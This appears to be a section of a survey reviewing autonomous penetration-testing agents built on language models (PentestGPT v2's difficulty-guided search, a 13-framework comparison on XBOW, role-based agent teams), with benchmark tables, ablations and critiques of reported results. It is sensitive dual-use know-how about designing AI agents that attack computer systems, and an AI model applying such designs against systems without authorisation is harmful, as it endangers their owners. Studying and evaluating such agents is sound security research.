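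CHECKMATE was tested more broadly, on a random sample of targets from VulHub, a public collection. Wang and colleagues argue that their planner doesn't need complete knowledge in advance, because the model fills in the effects of actions as the test proceeds. The model can add facts this way, but the loop has no step in which it adds a new action. VulHub also consists of published vulnerabilities, for which public tool collections often have a tool ready. When CHECKMATE runs out of actions, its algorithm reports the target as unsolvable. A definite stopping point is useful, but the report means only that nothing in the library worked.

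A model could in principle write the missing actions itself. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), models asked to write problem descriptions in PDDL, the standard input language for planners, usually got the syntax right on one benchmark, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of the descriptions had the correct meaning. Stronger models may do better, but such mistakes are hard to notice. For example, if a model gives an action a precondition that never holds, the planner will never list that action.

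## PentestGPT v2 and difficulty-guided search

CHECKMATE's planner can list the actions open to an agent, but it does not estimate how much work each one will take. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues presented PentestGPT v2, which estimates the difficulty of every line of attack and uses the estimate to decide what to do next. The paper's abstract calls the system Excalibur. They based the design on a study of how earlier frameworks fail.

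### Capability gaps and planning failures

Two of the researchers separately read the logs of 200 failed runs and noted the causes of failure without starting from a fixed list, a method called open coding. They then settled their disagreements by discussion.

The PentestGPT v2 paper divides agent failures into two types. In a capability gap (Type A), the agent states the right approach but can't carry it out, perhaps because it lacks a tool or gets the syntax wrong. In a planning failure (Type B), the agent has the tools and knowledge it needs, as its earlier successes in the log show, but chooses poor paths or forgets what it has found.

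| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| **Capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Planning failures** | **58%** |
| Forgotten context | 18% |
| Early commitment to one path | 16% |
| Reconnaissance that never leads to an attack | 12% |
| Failure to link the steps of an attack | 12% |

The mix of failures changes with task length. On the short challenges of the XBOW benchmark, capability gaps made up 68% of failures. On GOAD, which requires long chains of steps, planning failures made up 79%. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a wrong choice or lose track of a password it found earlier. The overall split of 42% to 58% therefore depends on how many logs came from each benchmark.

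To check the first category, the researchers gave the original PentestGPT the tool documentation it had lacked. Its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%, which removed only about 15% of the failures, compared with the 68% that Deng and colleagues attribute to capability gaps. Better tooling can provide more than documentation, but even v2's complete set of tools, tested with a much stronger model, removed only 30% of a plain agent's failures on XBOW. Some agents that failed on a faulty command would probably have run into a planning problem even if the command had worked.

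Deng and colleagues trace all the planning failures to one root cause: agents can't assess in real time whether a path is worth pursuing. An agent that can't estimate whether success is three steps away or 30 has no good reason to stop. This explains early commitment and endless reconnaissance well, but it explains forgetting less well, because a framework can save a password in a database without estimating difficulty, as v2 does.

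### Tools, facts and a tree outside the model

PentestGPT v2 is a single agent. It has a tool layer to close the capability gaps, and a memory and a search procedure to prevent the planning failures.

The tool layer gives the model access to 38 security tools through typed interfaces. Each interface specifies the tool's inputs, output format, and preconditions. The software can therefore reject malformed requests before running them, and the model receives structured results instead of raw text. The layer also contains "skills", which combine several tools and try an alternative if the preferred one fails. A retrieval collection holds tool manuals, known vulnerabilities indexed by software version, and general descriptions of attack techniques. Deng and colleagues left out walkthroughs, so the agent can't look up solutions to practice machines there.

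The memory is a database of hosts, services, login details, open sessions and vulnerabilities. Each entry has a timestamp and a link to the point in the search where the agent found it. Before each action, the software builds a context from the steps that led to the current point, the relevant facts from the database and short summaries of the other branches.

As the context approaches 40% of the window, the software starts summarising the less relevant parts. Beyond 70%, it removes older history but keeps the findings. The 40% limit comes from the study in which accuracy fell as the window filled but stayed above 90% until the window was 40% full. That study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all older than the models in v2's main tests, so the best limit for newer models may be different.

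The search works on a tree, like PentestGPT's original task tree, but ordinary code maintains it. Each node is an observation, an untested hypothesis or an action with its outcome. A node also has a promise score *φ* from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely it is to lead to a successful attack. The model sets the initial score of a hypothesis. After each action, the code updates the score:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.7\,\phi + 0.3\,r,$$

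where *r* is 1 for a success, 0.5 for a partial success and 0.1 for a failure. A branch that starts at 0.8 and then fails three times in a row drops to 0.59, 0.44 and 0.34.

### The difficulty index

Promise says nothing about effort. The system therefore computes a second number for each node, the task difficulty index:

$$D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 - E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 - S).$$

All four variables range from 0 to 1:

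- *H*, the horizon, is the model's estimate of how many steps remain. The code rescales the estimates so that the active branch with the fewest steps gets 0 and the one with the most gets 1.
- *E*, the evidence confidence, is the average strength of the evidence along the path to the node. A working login or other verified access counts as 1.0, a confirmed vulnerability with a public exploit as 0.8, a plausible match with a vulnerable version as 0.5, and a guess as 0.3.
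- *C*, the context load, is the fraction of the context window in use.
- *S*, the historical success rate, is the share of actions on the branch that have worked. Deng and colleagues apply Laplace smoothing, which in its usual form adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An untried branch then starts at 0.5, and three failures in a row bring it down to 0.2.

At each node, the agent attacks if the index is below 0.3 and gathers more information if it is above 0.6. For values in between, the code shows the model the index and its components and lets the model decide. If a branch's index stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the code abandons the branch.

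Suppose one branch has *H* = 0.5, *E* = 0.8, *C* = 0.3 and *S* = 0.5. The agent has good evidence and hasn't failed much yet. Another branch, later in the test, has *H* = 0.9, *E* = 0.5, *C* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.2. This branch looks long, and the agent has failed there repeatedly.

| Branch | 0.3*H* | 0.3(1 − *E*) | 0.2*C* | 0.2(1 − *S*) | Index | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.37 | The model decides |
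| Later | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.68 | Gather more information |

PentestGPT v2 rescales the horizon because models are bad at estimating its absolute value. In a pilot study of 50 logs, GPT-4o's estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, a large error when a whole attack on GOAD takes five to ten steps. The model was much better at ranking the branches, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect ranking).

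However, rescaling can change a branch's index even when the agent has learned nothing new about that branch. For example, three branches with estimates of 5, 10 and 25 steps have *H* values of 0, 0.25 and 1. If the agent abandons the longest branch, the 10-step branch becomes the longest and its *H* rises to 1. This adds 0.225 to its index, enough to move it from 0.4 to above 0.6.

The condition for abandoning a branch is also harder to meet than it looks. The lowest possible evidence score is 0.3, so after three straight failures the hardest possible branch has an index of 0.3 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.67 before the context term. It can pass 0.8 only if the context window is more than 65% full. Even with endless failures, the window would have to be more than 45% full. The shorter the memory keeps the context, the less often the rule can apply. Yet Deng and colleagues report that v2 abandoned an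 average of 4.2 branches per machine. Either the window was often very full, or the software applies the rule differently from the published formula.

### Choosing where to work next

The agent also has to choose which branch to work on. For this, v2 adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. A program for chess or Go can estimate the value of a move by simulating many continuations, but a tester can't simulate an unfamiliar system. PentestGPT v2 uses its promise scores and difficulty index instead, and picks the node with the highest value of

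$$U(n) = \phi(n) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_n}} - 0.5\,D(n),$$

where *N* is the total number of actions so far and *N*ₙ is the number on that branch. The middle term is a bonus for neglected branches. It shrinks as the agent works on a branch and slowly grows again while the agent works elsewhere.

For example, after 50 actions, an agent might have spent 20 on branch A, which has a promise of 0.8 and a difficulty of 0.3, and five on branch B, which has a promise of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0.6. A scores 0.8 + 0.63 − 0.15 = 1.28, and B scores 0.5 + 1.25 − 0.3 = 1.45. The agent chooses B, even though it is less promising and harder, because it has hardly tried it. If nothing else changes, the agent returns to A after two more actions on B. The formula thus keeps the agent from spending the whole test on the first promising branch it finds.

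One cycle of the search goes as follows:

1. The code selects the node with the highest *U* and computes its difficulty.
2. Depending on the index, the agent gathers information or attacks, or the model chooses between the two.
3. The code records the results in the database and updates the scores along the path.
4. If the attack opened a new machine, the code starts a new part of the tree there. It also passes any new login details to other branches that could use them.
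5. The code abandons the branch if it has remained too difficult.

New login details can also make an abandoned branch worth trying again. This is important on a company network, where an agent may be unable to enter a service for two hours, then log in easily once it finds the password on another machine.

Deng and colleagues tuned the weights and thresholds with GPT-4o on 30 retired Hack The Box machines outside their benchmark. The agent completed 73.8% of the sub-tasks with the chosen weights and 71.2% with four equal weights, so the exact values matter little. Removing the difficulty penalty from the selection formula reduced completion to 68.4%. Doubling the penalty reduced it to 69.8%, because the agent then avoided hard but feasible paths. With the chosen rule for abandoning branches, the agent wrongly abandoned 2.8% of branches. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers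 chose the settings that did best on the same 30 machines.

### Results against older frameworks

The main test compared v2 with the original PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent and VulnBot. Every framework ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both with and without extended reasoning. These were the results with extended reasoning:

| Underlying model | Framework | XBOW benchmark | Machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
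|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | PentestGPT v2 | 85% | 12 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Best older framework | 61% | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | PentestGPT v2 | 91% | 12 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Best older framework | 60% | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | PentestGPT v2 | 79% | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Best older framework | 54% | 8 | 2 |

Without extended reasoning, v2 scored 76% to 81% on XBOW, well ahead of every older framework using extended reasoning. According to the paper, extended reasoning adds 6 to 10 percentage points on XBOW for all systems, but v2 gained only three with Gemini.

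The paper is inconsistent about whether its results are means or the best of three runs, but this doesn't exaggerate v2's lead. With GPT-5.2 and Opus, v2 solved 12 machines and the same four GOAD hosts in all three runs, so its mean and best results are the same. If the older frameworks' figures are from their best runs, their means can't be higher.

The difference in tools is a more serious problem. Each older framework kept its own way of calling tools, while v2 had 38 carefully prepared tools. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements therefore reflect both the tools and the planning. They left out Cochise because it specialises in Active Directory, which would have made the comparison uneven, but in their earlier test of five older frameworks it didn't compromise more than two GOAD hosts either.

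A much simpler design comes close on XBOW. Deng and colleagues report that the public version 1.0 of PentestGPT, which runs a general coding agent through a fixed series of stages, solved 90 of the 104 challenges (86.5%) in December 2025. The benchmark therefore leaves little room to show the value of a difficulty index. It is also becoming harder to run. pwnkit's *Let autonomous AI agents hack you*, a page promoting a rival tool, reports that 39 of the challenges no longer build without repairs because they rely on archived software packages.

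### What each part added

The ablation is better evidence than the comparison with older frameworks because it adds v2's parts one at a time to the same agent. It starts with GPT-5.2, using extended reasoning, in a plain loop with access to a command line and the most recent part of the record.

| Configuration | XBOW benchmark | Machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 54% | 8 | 2 |
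| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty-guided search as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With the memory as well (full v2) | 85% | 12 | 4 |

With the same model, the plain loop does about as well as the older frameworks. It beats the original PentestGPT and AutoPT on XBOW and GOAD, and is one machine behind VulnBot and PentestAgent. With the tool layer added, it matches or beats each of them on all three benchmarks. Much of the older frameworks' planning therefore seems to have added little with this model.

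The tool layer made no difference on GOAD, which is consistent with the diagnosis that long attacks mostly fail for reasons other than tooling. With the tools held constant, search and memory together added 17 percentage points on XBOW, three more machines, and two more hosts on GOAD. These gains are the best estimates of what v2's approach to planning contributes. The XBOW gain is smaller than the headline gap on that benchmark, but the gains on the machines and GOAD are as large as the headline gaps there.

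It is harder to say how much of this gain comes from estimating difficulty. The researchers added the tree, the index and the rule for abandoning branches together, so a tree without the index might have achieved part of the gain. They conclude that the index helps beyond the tree structure alone. The closest support is the tuning experiment, where removing the difficulty penalty lowered performance by 5.4 percentage points, but the index still determined when to attack and when to abandon a branch.

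The order in which the parts were added also matters, because no version had the memory without the search. On GOAD, the search and the memory each added one host, but the memory might have added more if it had come first, since a stored password is useful under any plan. The difficulty index also uses the context load, which the memory controls, so their effects can't be fully separated.

GOAD has only five hosts, so each one changes the score in the last column by 20 percentage points. PentestGPT v2 reached the same four hosts in three runs, which shows that it is reliable on this network but not how it would do on a different one. The fifth host controls the central domain. According to Deng and colleagues, v2 identified the right attack but ran out of tokens before completing it, so a higher token limit might have raised the score to five.

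### How the search behaved and what it cost

The researchers also compared how v2 and the original PentestGPT searched the 13 machines:

| Average per machine | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Share of moves that returned to an earlier point | 8% | 34% |
| Depth before changing direction (steps) | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Successful changes of direction | 0.4 | 2.6 |

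The new agent tried more than twice as many branches and left each one much sooner, as its design should make it do. Its successful changes of direction suggest that at least some of this switching was useful. But more backtracking is not always better. In the tuning experiment, the strongest difficulty penalty made the agent backtrack 51% of the time, and it completed fewer sub-tasks.

With GPT-5.2, a typical XBOW challenge took 12 model calls and 3.2 minutes and cost $0.18. A practice machine took 42 minutes and cost $4.20. The whole GOAD network took 234 calls and just over three hours and cost $28.50, or about $7 for each compromised host. Deng and colleagues describe v2 as 1.8 times as cost-effective as the older frameworks on XBOW and 1.7 times on GOAD. These ratios match model calls per success, not fees, which also rise with the length of each call's context.

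The paper's total is also hard to square with these prices. At the median costs for v2, running all three benchmarks once costs about $102. The study ran them 90 times, across five frameworks, six model settings and three trials, for an estimated total of $2,760, or about $31 each time. Either the older frameworks or the other settings were far cheaper than v2 with GPT-5.2, or one of the estimates is wrong.

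### Falafel and PlayerTwo

Two machines from the benchmark show when it helps to abandon an approach early. On Falafel, a hard Hack The Box machine, a login page blocks access to the rest of the system. The original PentestGPT obtained password hashes from the site's database and tried to crack them. After 47 failed attempts, its context was so cluttered that it never looked for another way past the login.

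PentestGPT v2 also started by trying to crack the passwords. As the failures accumulated, the branch's difficulty index rose, which led the agent to abandon that approach and examine the login check itself. Documentation from the retrieval collection on a relevant kind of flaw then showed it how to get in without the password. The agent still had to take over several accounts in turn to become administrator, and the memory kept the login details it found along the way.

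PlayerTwo is the one machine v2 failed to solve. It runs a game service with its own communication protocol. The agent correctly identified the service and planned to test how it reacted to unusual input. But the protocol has no public documentation, so the agent had nothing to retrieve, and the model couldn't predict how many steps an unknown protocol would need. After three failed attempts, the code abandoned the branch, even though it was the right path.

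In both cases, the index was high because the agent had failed repeatedly and the goal was still distant. On Falafel this was a good reason to leave the path, but on PlayerTwo the agent needed to stay and figure out how the protocol worked. The index doesn't show whether a path is merely hard or the problem is of a new kind. Deng and colleagues accept this limitation and conclude that v2 improves the search through known attacks but doesn't help invent new ones.

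A higher limit on failed attempts would give the agent more time on unfamiliar problems, but it would also waste more effort on real dead ends. In the tuning results, allowing four attempts instead of three reduced wrongly abandoned branches from 2.8% to 1.9% but raised the average number of wasted attempts from 4.1 to 5.8. Even four attempts would be very few for an agent working on an undocumented protocol.

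Honeypots can also distort the index. These are fake services that defenders set up to look vulnerable and raise an alarm when attacked. A convincing one would produce strong evidence and therefore a low difficulty score, which would encourage the agent to attack. Deng and colleagues say v2 has little protection against this.

Models may also have memorised solutions to the 13 machines, because Hack The Box publishes official walkthroughs once it retires a machine. Deng and colleagues reply that their planning methods don't depend on knowing particular vulnerabilities. But a walkthrough also gives the order of the steps, so a model that has memorised one needs less planning. Memorisation could inflate the number of solved machines, though it affects all versions in the ablation alike.

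Deng and colleagues counted two hard machines in the original benchmark. The 2026 paper reports that v2 solved "both" hard machines, Falafel and Joker, but it also rates PlayerTwo as hard, so two out of three would be a fairer description.

### The live season

Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2 in Season 8 of Hack The Box's live competition, which ran from May to August 2025. It solved 10 of the 13 new machines, including all four easy ones, all four medium ones and two of the three hard ones. It solved neither of the two rated "insane", the highest difficulty. On the three machines it failed, it ran out of paths to try. The paper reports that it placed in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants.

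The dates don't fit easily with this account. The paper names Claude Opus 4.1 as the underlying model, which Anthropic announced on 5 August in *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025). Hack The Box's *Sharpen your offensive skills with Season 8* (2025) says the first machine appeared on 17 May and the season lasted 13 weeks. JXoaT's *Don’t get crushed under the pressure in Season 8* (2025) describes one new machine per week. On that schedule, 12 of the 13 machines came out before the model did, and the last came out on 9 August.

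The ranking is even harder to explain. Under the rules Hack The Box announced for its second season in 2023, a machine counted only if players solved it within a week of its release. If the same rule applied in 2025, an agent running on Opus 4.1 could have scored on only the last two machines. The researchers may have used an earlier model for most of the season and named only the final one. They may also have solved the older machines late, in which case the solutions could be genuine but the rank would still be unexplained.

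Attempts made before the season ended would still have preceded the official walkthroughs. Later attempts would not have this protection, so the live test would lose its main advantage over the benchmark.

The number of competitors is also uncertain. JXoaT reports 26,000 participants in Season 7, and Hack The Box's *Summon your strength for Season 9* (2025) says Season 8 had more competitors than any earlier season. The paper's 8,036 active participants must therefore be a narrower group, perhaps the players who solved at least one machine.

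PentestGPT v2 solved all eight easy and medium machines, but that is too few to support Deng and colleagues' inference that it is ready for typical company systems. An agent with an 80% chance on each would solve all eight about 17% of the time. The competition machines were also single hosts with a guaranteed way in, and nobody was defending them.

The developers have since moved the public tool to a simpler design. Its documentation describes a supervisor that chooses one task at a time, an executor that carries it out and a database that stores the evidence. The agent keeps no backlog of speculative ideas and has no retrieval service. Its main known weakness is that older results can drop out of the supervisor's view, which leads it to repeat earlier discoveries.

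## Single agents and teams compared on the same targets

Most results for team frameworks come from the frameworks' own developers, who chose the targets, the model and the competing systems. Two studies from 2026 make the comparison more even. Peng and colleagues ran 13 existing frameworks on the same challenges with the same underlying model. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues started with a single agent and added roles step by step.

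### Thirteen frameworks on one model

Peng and colleagues chose 13 open-source frameworks that were available by 1 January 2026, could run a test from start to finish, and differed in design. Some, such as VulnBot, came with a research paper. Others existed only as code, often without instructions, so the researchers had to work out their designs from the code and logs.

All the frameworks ran on DeepSeek v3.2, an open Chinese model. The targets were 22 of the 104 challenges in the XBOW benchmark: nine easy, nine medium and four hard. The researchers left out pure puzzles that don't resemble flaws in real systems. Each framework kept its default step limit and attempted every challenge twice, with its memory cleared and the target restored between attempts.

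A captured flag earned two points on an easy challenge, three on a medium one and five on a hard one. The maximum over both attempts is therefore

$$2 \times (9 \times 2 + 9 \times 3 + 4 \times 5) = 130.$$

The table gives the points and the number of flags behind them, which follows from the published subtotals.

| Framework | Design in practice | Easy flags (of 18) | Medium flags (of 18) | Hard flags (of 8) | Points (of 130) |
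|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Team | 18 | 14 | 2 | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | Team | 13 | 14 | 3 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | Single agent | 17 | 11 | 2 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Team | 14 | 13 | 2 | 77 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 17 | 8 | 2 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | Single agent | 14 | 9 | 0 | 55 |
| newmapta | Team | 15 | 8 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | Team | 12 | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | Team | 9 | 8 | 0 | 42 |
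| CHYing | Team | 11 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent-autopt | Planner and executor | 9 | 3 | 1 | 32 |
| VulnBot | Team | 9 | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT (modified) | Modules with a task tree | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Together, the frameworks captured 71% of the possible flags on easy challenges, 45% on medium ones and 12% on hard ones. Seven of the 13 never captured a hard flag.

Small gaps in the ranking mean little. LuaN1aoAgent and XBow-Competition both captured 30 flags, and LuaN1aoAgent is six points ahead only because more of its flags came from harder challenges. If a framework has an even chance of solving each of five medium challenges and always gets the same result on the rest, its score has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The difference between two such frameworks' scores has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. Chance could easily explain CTFSOLVER's five-point lead over LuaN1aoAgent,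 but not its 61-point lead over VulnBot.

### The single agents near the top

Two of the three frameworks that the table lists as single agents were designed with a second agent. In CyberStrikeAI, that agent summarises the record when the context window is nearly full, but every run ended before that point. XBow-Competition has a sub-agent for writing scripts, which the main agent never called. The third, Tinyctfer, was designed as a single agent. In practice, all three ran a plain observe-think-act loop and finished in the top six. They averaged 67 points, compared with 51 for the other ten frameworks.

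Peng and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the challenges, in which each response from a web application usually affects what to try next. It therefore helps if the agent that chose the last action also reads the result and still has the whole record. A team has to pass that information between agents and can lose some of it each time.

However, much of the single agents' success may come from the commercial products they were built on. Tinyctfer uses Claude Code and XBow-Competition uses Kimi CLI, both general coding agents with well-tested memory management. The two coding agents scored 69 and 72 with little more than a short prompt. CyberStrikeAI, whose developers wrote their own loop, captured no hard flags and finished only one point ahead of the newmapta team.

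The model can also affect whether a framework works as a single agent. When Peng and colleagues ran XBow-Competition with Claude Opus 4.6, its main agent began to use the sub-agent on a few of the harder challenges.

### Parallel attempts and shared graphs

CTFSOLVER, which came first, divides the work as follows:

1. An explorer agent browses the website and follows its links. Another agent extracts useful details, such as user names, from each page.
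2. The framework checks every page against a small library of ready-made tests for known vulnerabilities.
3. If these find nothing, a planning agent studies the pages and suggests several kinds of flaw that might be present.
4. A separate agent investigates each suggestion, all of them at the same time. Each has its own context and can take up to 30 rounds. When one of them captures the flag, the framework stops the rest.

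The agents in the last step differ only in the suggestion they receive, and they rarely exchange information. Peng and colleagues consider this stage closer to several single agents running in parallel than to a team. CTFSOLVER's success is therefore better evidence for trying several leads at once than for specialised roles. The parallel attempts also protect against the common mistake of spending a whole test on the first promising lead, without needing a difficulty estimate like the one in PentestGPT v2.

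CTFSOLVER gets more attempts per run than its rivals, but its successful runs used only slightly more tokens than XBow-Competition's, averaging about 0.71 million compared with 0.68 million on easy challenges and 1.54 million compared with 1.52 million on medium ones. It made more than twice as many model calls, but each was shorter, because a single agent sends its whole growing record to the model every time. These averages exclude failed runs, in which none of the parallel agents stops early, so CTFSOLVER's token use could compare less favourably across all runs.

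Independent attempts work poorly for attacks that combine several discoveries. One medium-difficulty challenge required the agent to link two flaws. CTFSOLVER solved it in one of its two runs. Peng and colleagues attribute that success to coincidence, because an agent stuck on one flaw happened to pick up a clue left by another agent.

LuaN1aoAgent, which came second, is built for such combinations. Its agents share two graphs. One, like VulnBot's, contains the tasks and their dependencies. The other, called a causal graph, links each piece of evidence to the hypothesis it supports, then to a vulnerability and a possible exploit, with a confidence level for each link. After each task, a reflecting agent reviews the result and classifies any failure. If the strategy itself was wrong, another agent replaces only that branch of the plan.

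LuaN1aoAgent's agents all read and edit the same graphs, so they depend less on one another's summaries. The system captured three of the eight hard flags, the most in the comparison. Peng and colleagues credit its causal graph with keeping several earlier findings available on one of those challenges.

But LuaN1aoAgent did worse on easy challenges than six of its rivals, including all three single agents. On one easy challenge, it had already gained higher privileges but kept trying to get further, and overlooked information it had collected earlier from the home page. Its successful runs also took much longer than XBow-Competition's, averaging about 54 minutes on both easy and medium challenges, compared with 8 minutes on easy ones and 15 on medium ones.

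LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark, which adds its saved notes to every model call, each solved the challenge with two linked flaws in one of two runs. Peng and colleagues see this as a stable ability, because the failed runs had also recorded that the flaws needed to be combined. The evidence is thin, though, since each of the two plain coding agents also succeeded in one of two runs without a shared graph.

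### How other teams lost ground

H-Pentest's executor got conflicting advice from its three planners, and sometimes followed one kind of suggestion too closely and neglected the others. The framework also starts compressing its record at only 6,400 tokens, keeping the four latest messages in full and summarising older ones. The summary may drop a minor detail from an early page that matters only much later in a web test, so fixing the planners alone might not have been enough.

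In CHYing, an adviser suggests strategies to a main agent, which assigns the work to one of two executors. The agents' templated messages lost facts and the links between those facts. LuaN1aoAgent keeps both facts and links as separate entries in its graphs.

Some of CHYing's other problems had little to do with teamwork. A script inspects the target before the adviser makes its first plan, but it doesn't search for hidden directories, so the plan mainly covers the starting page. The developers wrote a tool for saving discoveries but never connected it to any of the agents. CHYing also submitted or accepted false flags on nine of the 22 challenges. In one case, an agent wrote a placeholder for the flag in its own text, and the surrounding software submitted it as the answer.

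CHYing's score of 40 points therefore reflects its unfinished software as well as its separation of adviser and executor. It is also unclear how much coordination problems lowered the scores of the other low-scoring teams, because the evidence consists of examples from the logs, without a count of how many failures each problem caused.

### Contest entries and familiar targets

Tencent Cloud's *Tsec-Hackathon*, the organisers' collection of projects, lists ten of the 13 frameworks as entries in an earlier contest for automated penetration testing, held in November 2025. The contest attracted 238 teams, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025). The other three frameworks, CTFSOLVER, VulnBot and PentestGPT, are not on the published list, but the list is incomplete. Peng and colleagues cite CTFSOLVER as an example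 of the new designs that such contests encouraged.

The contest's targets may have been similar to the XBOW challenges. SourcePulse's *Tsec-Hackathon by Yeti-791*, a software directory's summary of the project, describes the targets as self-developed and "benchmarked against XBOW", which could mean that the organisers modelled them on the benchmark or only compared them with it. The XBOW challenges had been public for a year by the time of the contest, so entrants could have practised on them. None of these sources shows that a team tuned its framework to the 22 challenges in the later test.

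The most suspicious case is CTFSOLVER, whose library of ready-made tests covers known flaws in only a few products. One of those flaws is the solution to one of the 22 challenges. CTFSOLVER solved that challenge in both of its runs, while the other 12 frameworks and the two coding agents together solved it in six of 28. The developers may have prepared for the benchmark, or they may have chosen a well-known flaw.

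The library explains little of CTFSOLVER's lead. Without it, the framework scored 84 points instead of 88, which would still put it first. That experiment doesn't rule out tuning elsewhere, such as in the prompts or the tools for particular kinds of web flaw.

The contest results agree only partly with the later ranking by Peng and colleagues, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 across the ten frameworks that appear in both. Cruiser and CHYing placed eighth and ninth in the contest but scored only 42 and 40 points in the later test, while CyberStrikeAI placed 17th and scored 55. A framework's position appears to depend a good deal on the test conditions.

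Experience with web contests probably helped the entries as a group. VulnBot and PentestGPT, which came last, were designed for machines with several network services, where much of the work is scanning and choosing between services. The version of PentestGPT tested was also an outside project's adaptation that runs without a human operator.

### Why VulnBot did better elsewhere

VulnBot looks much stronger in the February 2026 study by Deng and colleagues than in the test by Peng and colleagues. In Deng's study, it solved nine of 13 practice machines with GPT-5.2, and only PentestGPT v2 solved more. In Peng's test, it captured the flag in only 12 of 44 runs and came second to last.

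The two rankings conflict less than they seem to. Only VulnBot and the original PentestGPT appear in both, and VulnBot ranked higher both times. Deng and colleagues compared VulnBot with other research frameworks, while Peng and colleagues compared it mostly with newer contest entries, so its rank could fall even if its performance stayed the same.

Its success rate did differ, however, and the most obvious of several possible causes is the model. Deng and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and two other leading commercial models, while Peng and colleagues used the ordinary chat version of DeepSeek v3.2. VulnBot needs a model that can keep a task graph in order and write good summaries between phases, so a weaker model may hurt its performance more than a plain loop's.

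VulnBot's reconnaissance and scanning phases are useful on a machine with several services. They have less to find in an XBOW challenge, which gives the agent the address of a single web application, so careful exploration of the site becomes more important.

The studies also scored repeated runs differently. Deng and colleagues reported the best of three runs on machines, while Peng and colleagues added up the flags from both runs. A best-of score favors frameworks whose results vary between runs. In its own evaluation, VulnBot solved 30% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but succeeded in fewer than 12% of individual runs.

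Practical faults may have widened the gap further. During one challenge, VulnBot failed to install a program it needed and then tried to use it anyway. This triggered an installation prompt that VulnBot could not answer, so the process hung. Such a command can block the framework for up to two minutes, and VulnBot's successful runs on easy challenges took 57 minutes on average. Repairing such faults before testing would raise the score without changing the design.

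### Building a team one role at a time

Bouchari and colleagues avoided most of these differences by building all their designs themselves. Every design had the same basic prompt, the same tools for running commands and Python programs, and the same way of summarising a long record. Their comparison comes closest to a fair test of a team because the division of roles is the main thing that changes.

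The simplest design is a single executor, which explores the target, makes a plan and carries it out. The next design adds an evaluator. Before each action, the executor has to give its reason, and the evaluator scores it. If the score is low, the evaluator blocks the action and suggests an improvement, up to three times per step. But the evaluator judges each action separately, without the full record, so it can't easily tell whether a sensible-looking action fits the rest of the attack.

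The largest design adds a reconnaissance agent, which explores the target first, and a planner, which then identifies the probable vulnerability and writes a plan for the executor and the evaluator. The evaluator judges each action against this plan.

The researchers chose 30 XBOW challenges (10 easy, 16 medium and 4 hard) and solved them all by hand to produce reference solutions. Each design attempted every challenge three times with GPT-5 and a limit of 50 steps.

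| Design | Solved at least once (of 30) | Solved all three times (of 30) | Successful runs (of 90) | Average steps | Average cost | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 5.6 |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 13.3 |
| Full team | 19 | 16 | 53 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 15.4 |

All three designs had the same best-of-three score, but the team was more reliable across individual runs. If all three solved the same 19 challenges, the success rate on those challenges was 79% for the lone executor and 93% for the full team. That gain of eight runs is modest, and it comes from at most seven challenges, because the executor solved the other 12 every time.

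Adding the roles also saved money. Including the cost of failed runs, the full team cost about $1.00 per successful run, and the lone executor $1.80. Successful runs took about 11 steps under every design, so the reduction in steps came from the failed runs. By a rough calculation, half of it came from having fewer failures and half from giving up on them sooner.

The logs show why the executor's failures lasted so long. In one run, it found a way around a website's input filter at step 31 but spent much of the rest of the run searching image files for the flag. Bouchari and colleagues call this behavior "scholar-like enumeration". A plan reduces it by giving the executor a reason to keep working on a confirmed discovery.

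The full team was more reliable than the executor alone but took almost three times as long, because it ran the planner and the evaluator even on challenges that needed neither. On a paid test lasting several days, a few extra minutes per target would hardly matter.

In the study, the team's planner recognised the vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the executor successfully exploited 19 of those. Seven of the 11 failures therefore came from vulnerabilities the planner did not recognise, so adding another agent to check individual actions would help little unless it could also recognise vulnerabilities that the planner misses.

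At least three of the four failed attacks had a simpler cause. The three challenges on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in a visitor's browser, required a browser, which the agents didn't have. Without those three, each design's best-of-three score would be 19 of 27, or 70%. Another challenge required two actions at almost the same time, but the executor could only take one action at a time.

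Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19 of the 30 challenges, with one attempt at each. It cost $1.26 per challenge, about twice as much as the full team, but took less than five minutes on average. Since it used a different model, this comparison doesn't show how much the team's design helped. The model clearly matters, because the lone executor solved only nine challenges with the older GPT-4.1.

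### Longer tests and newer teams

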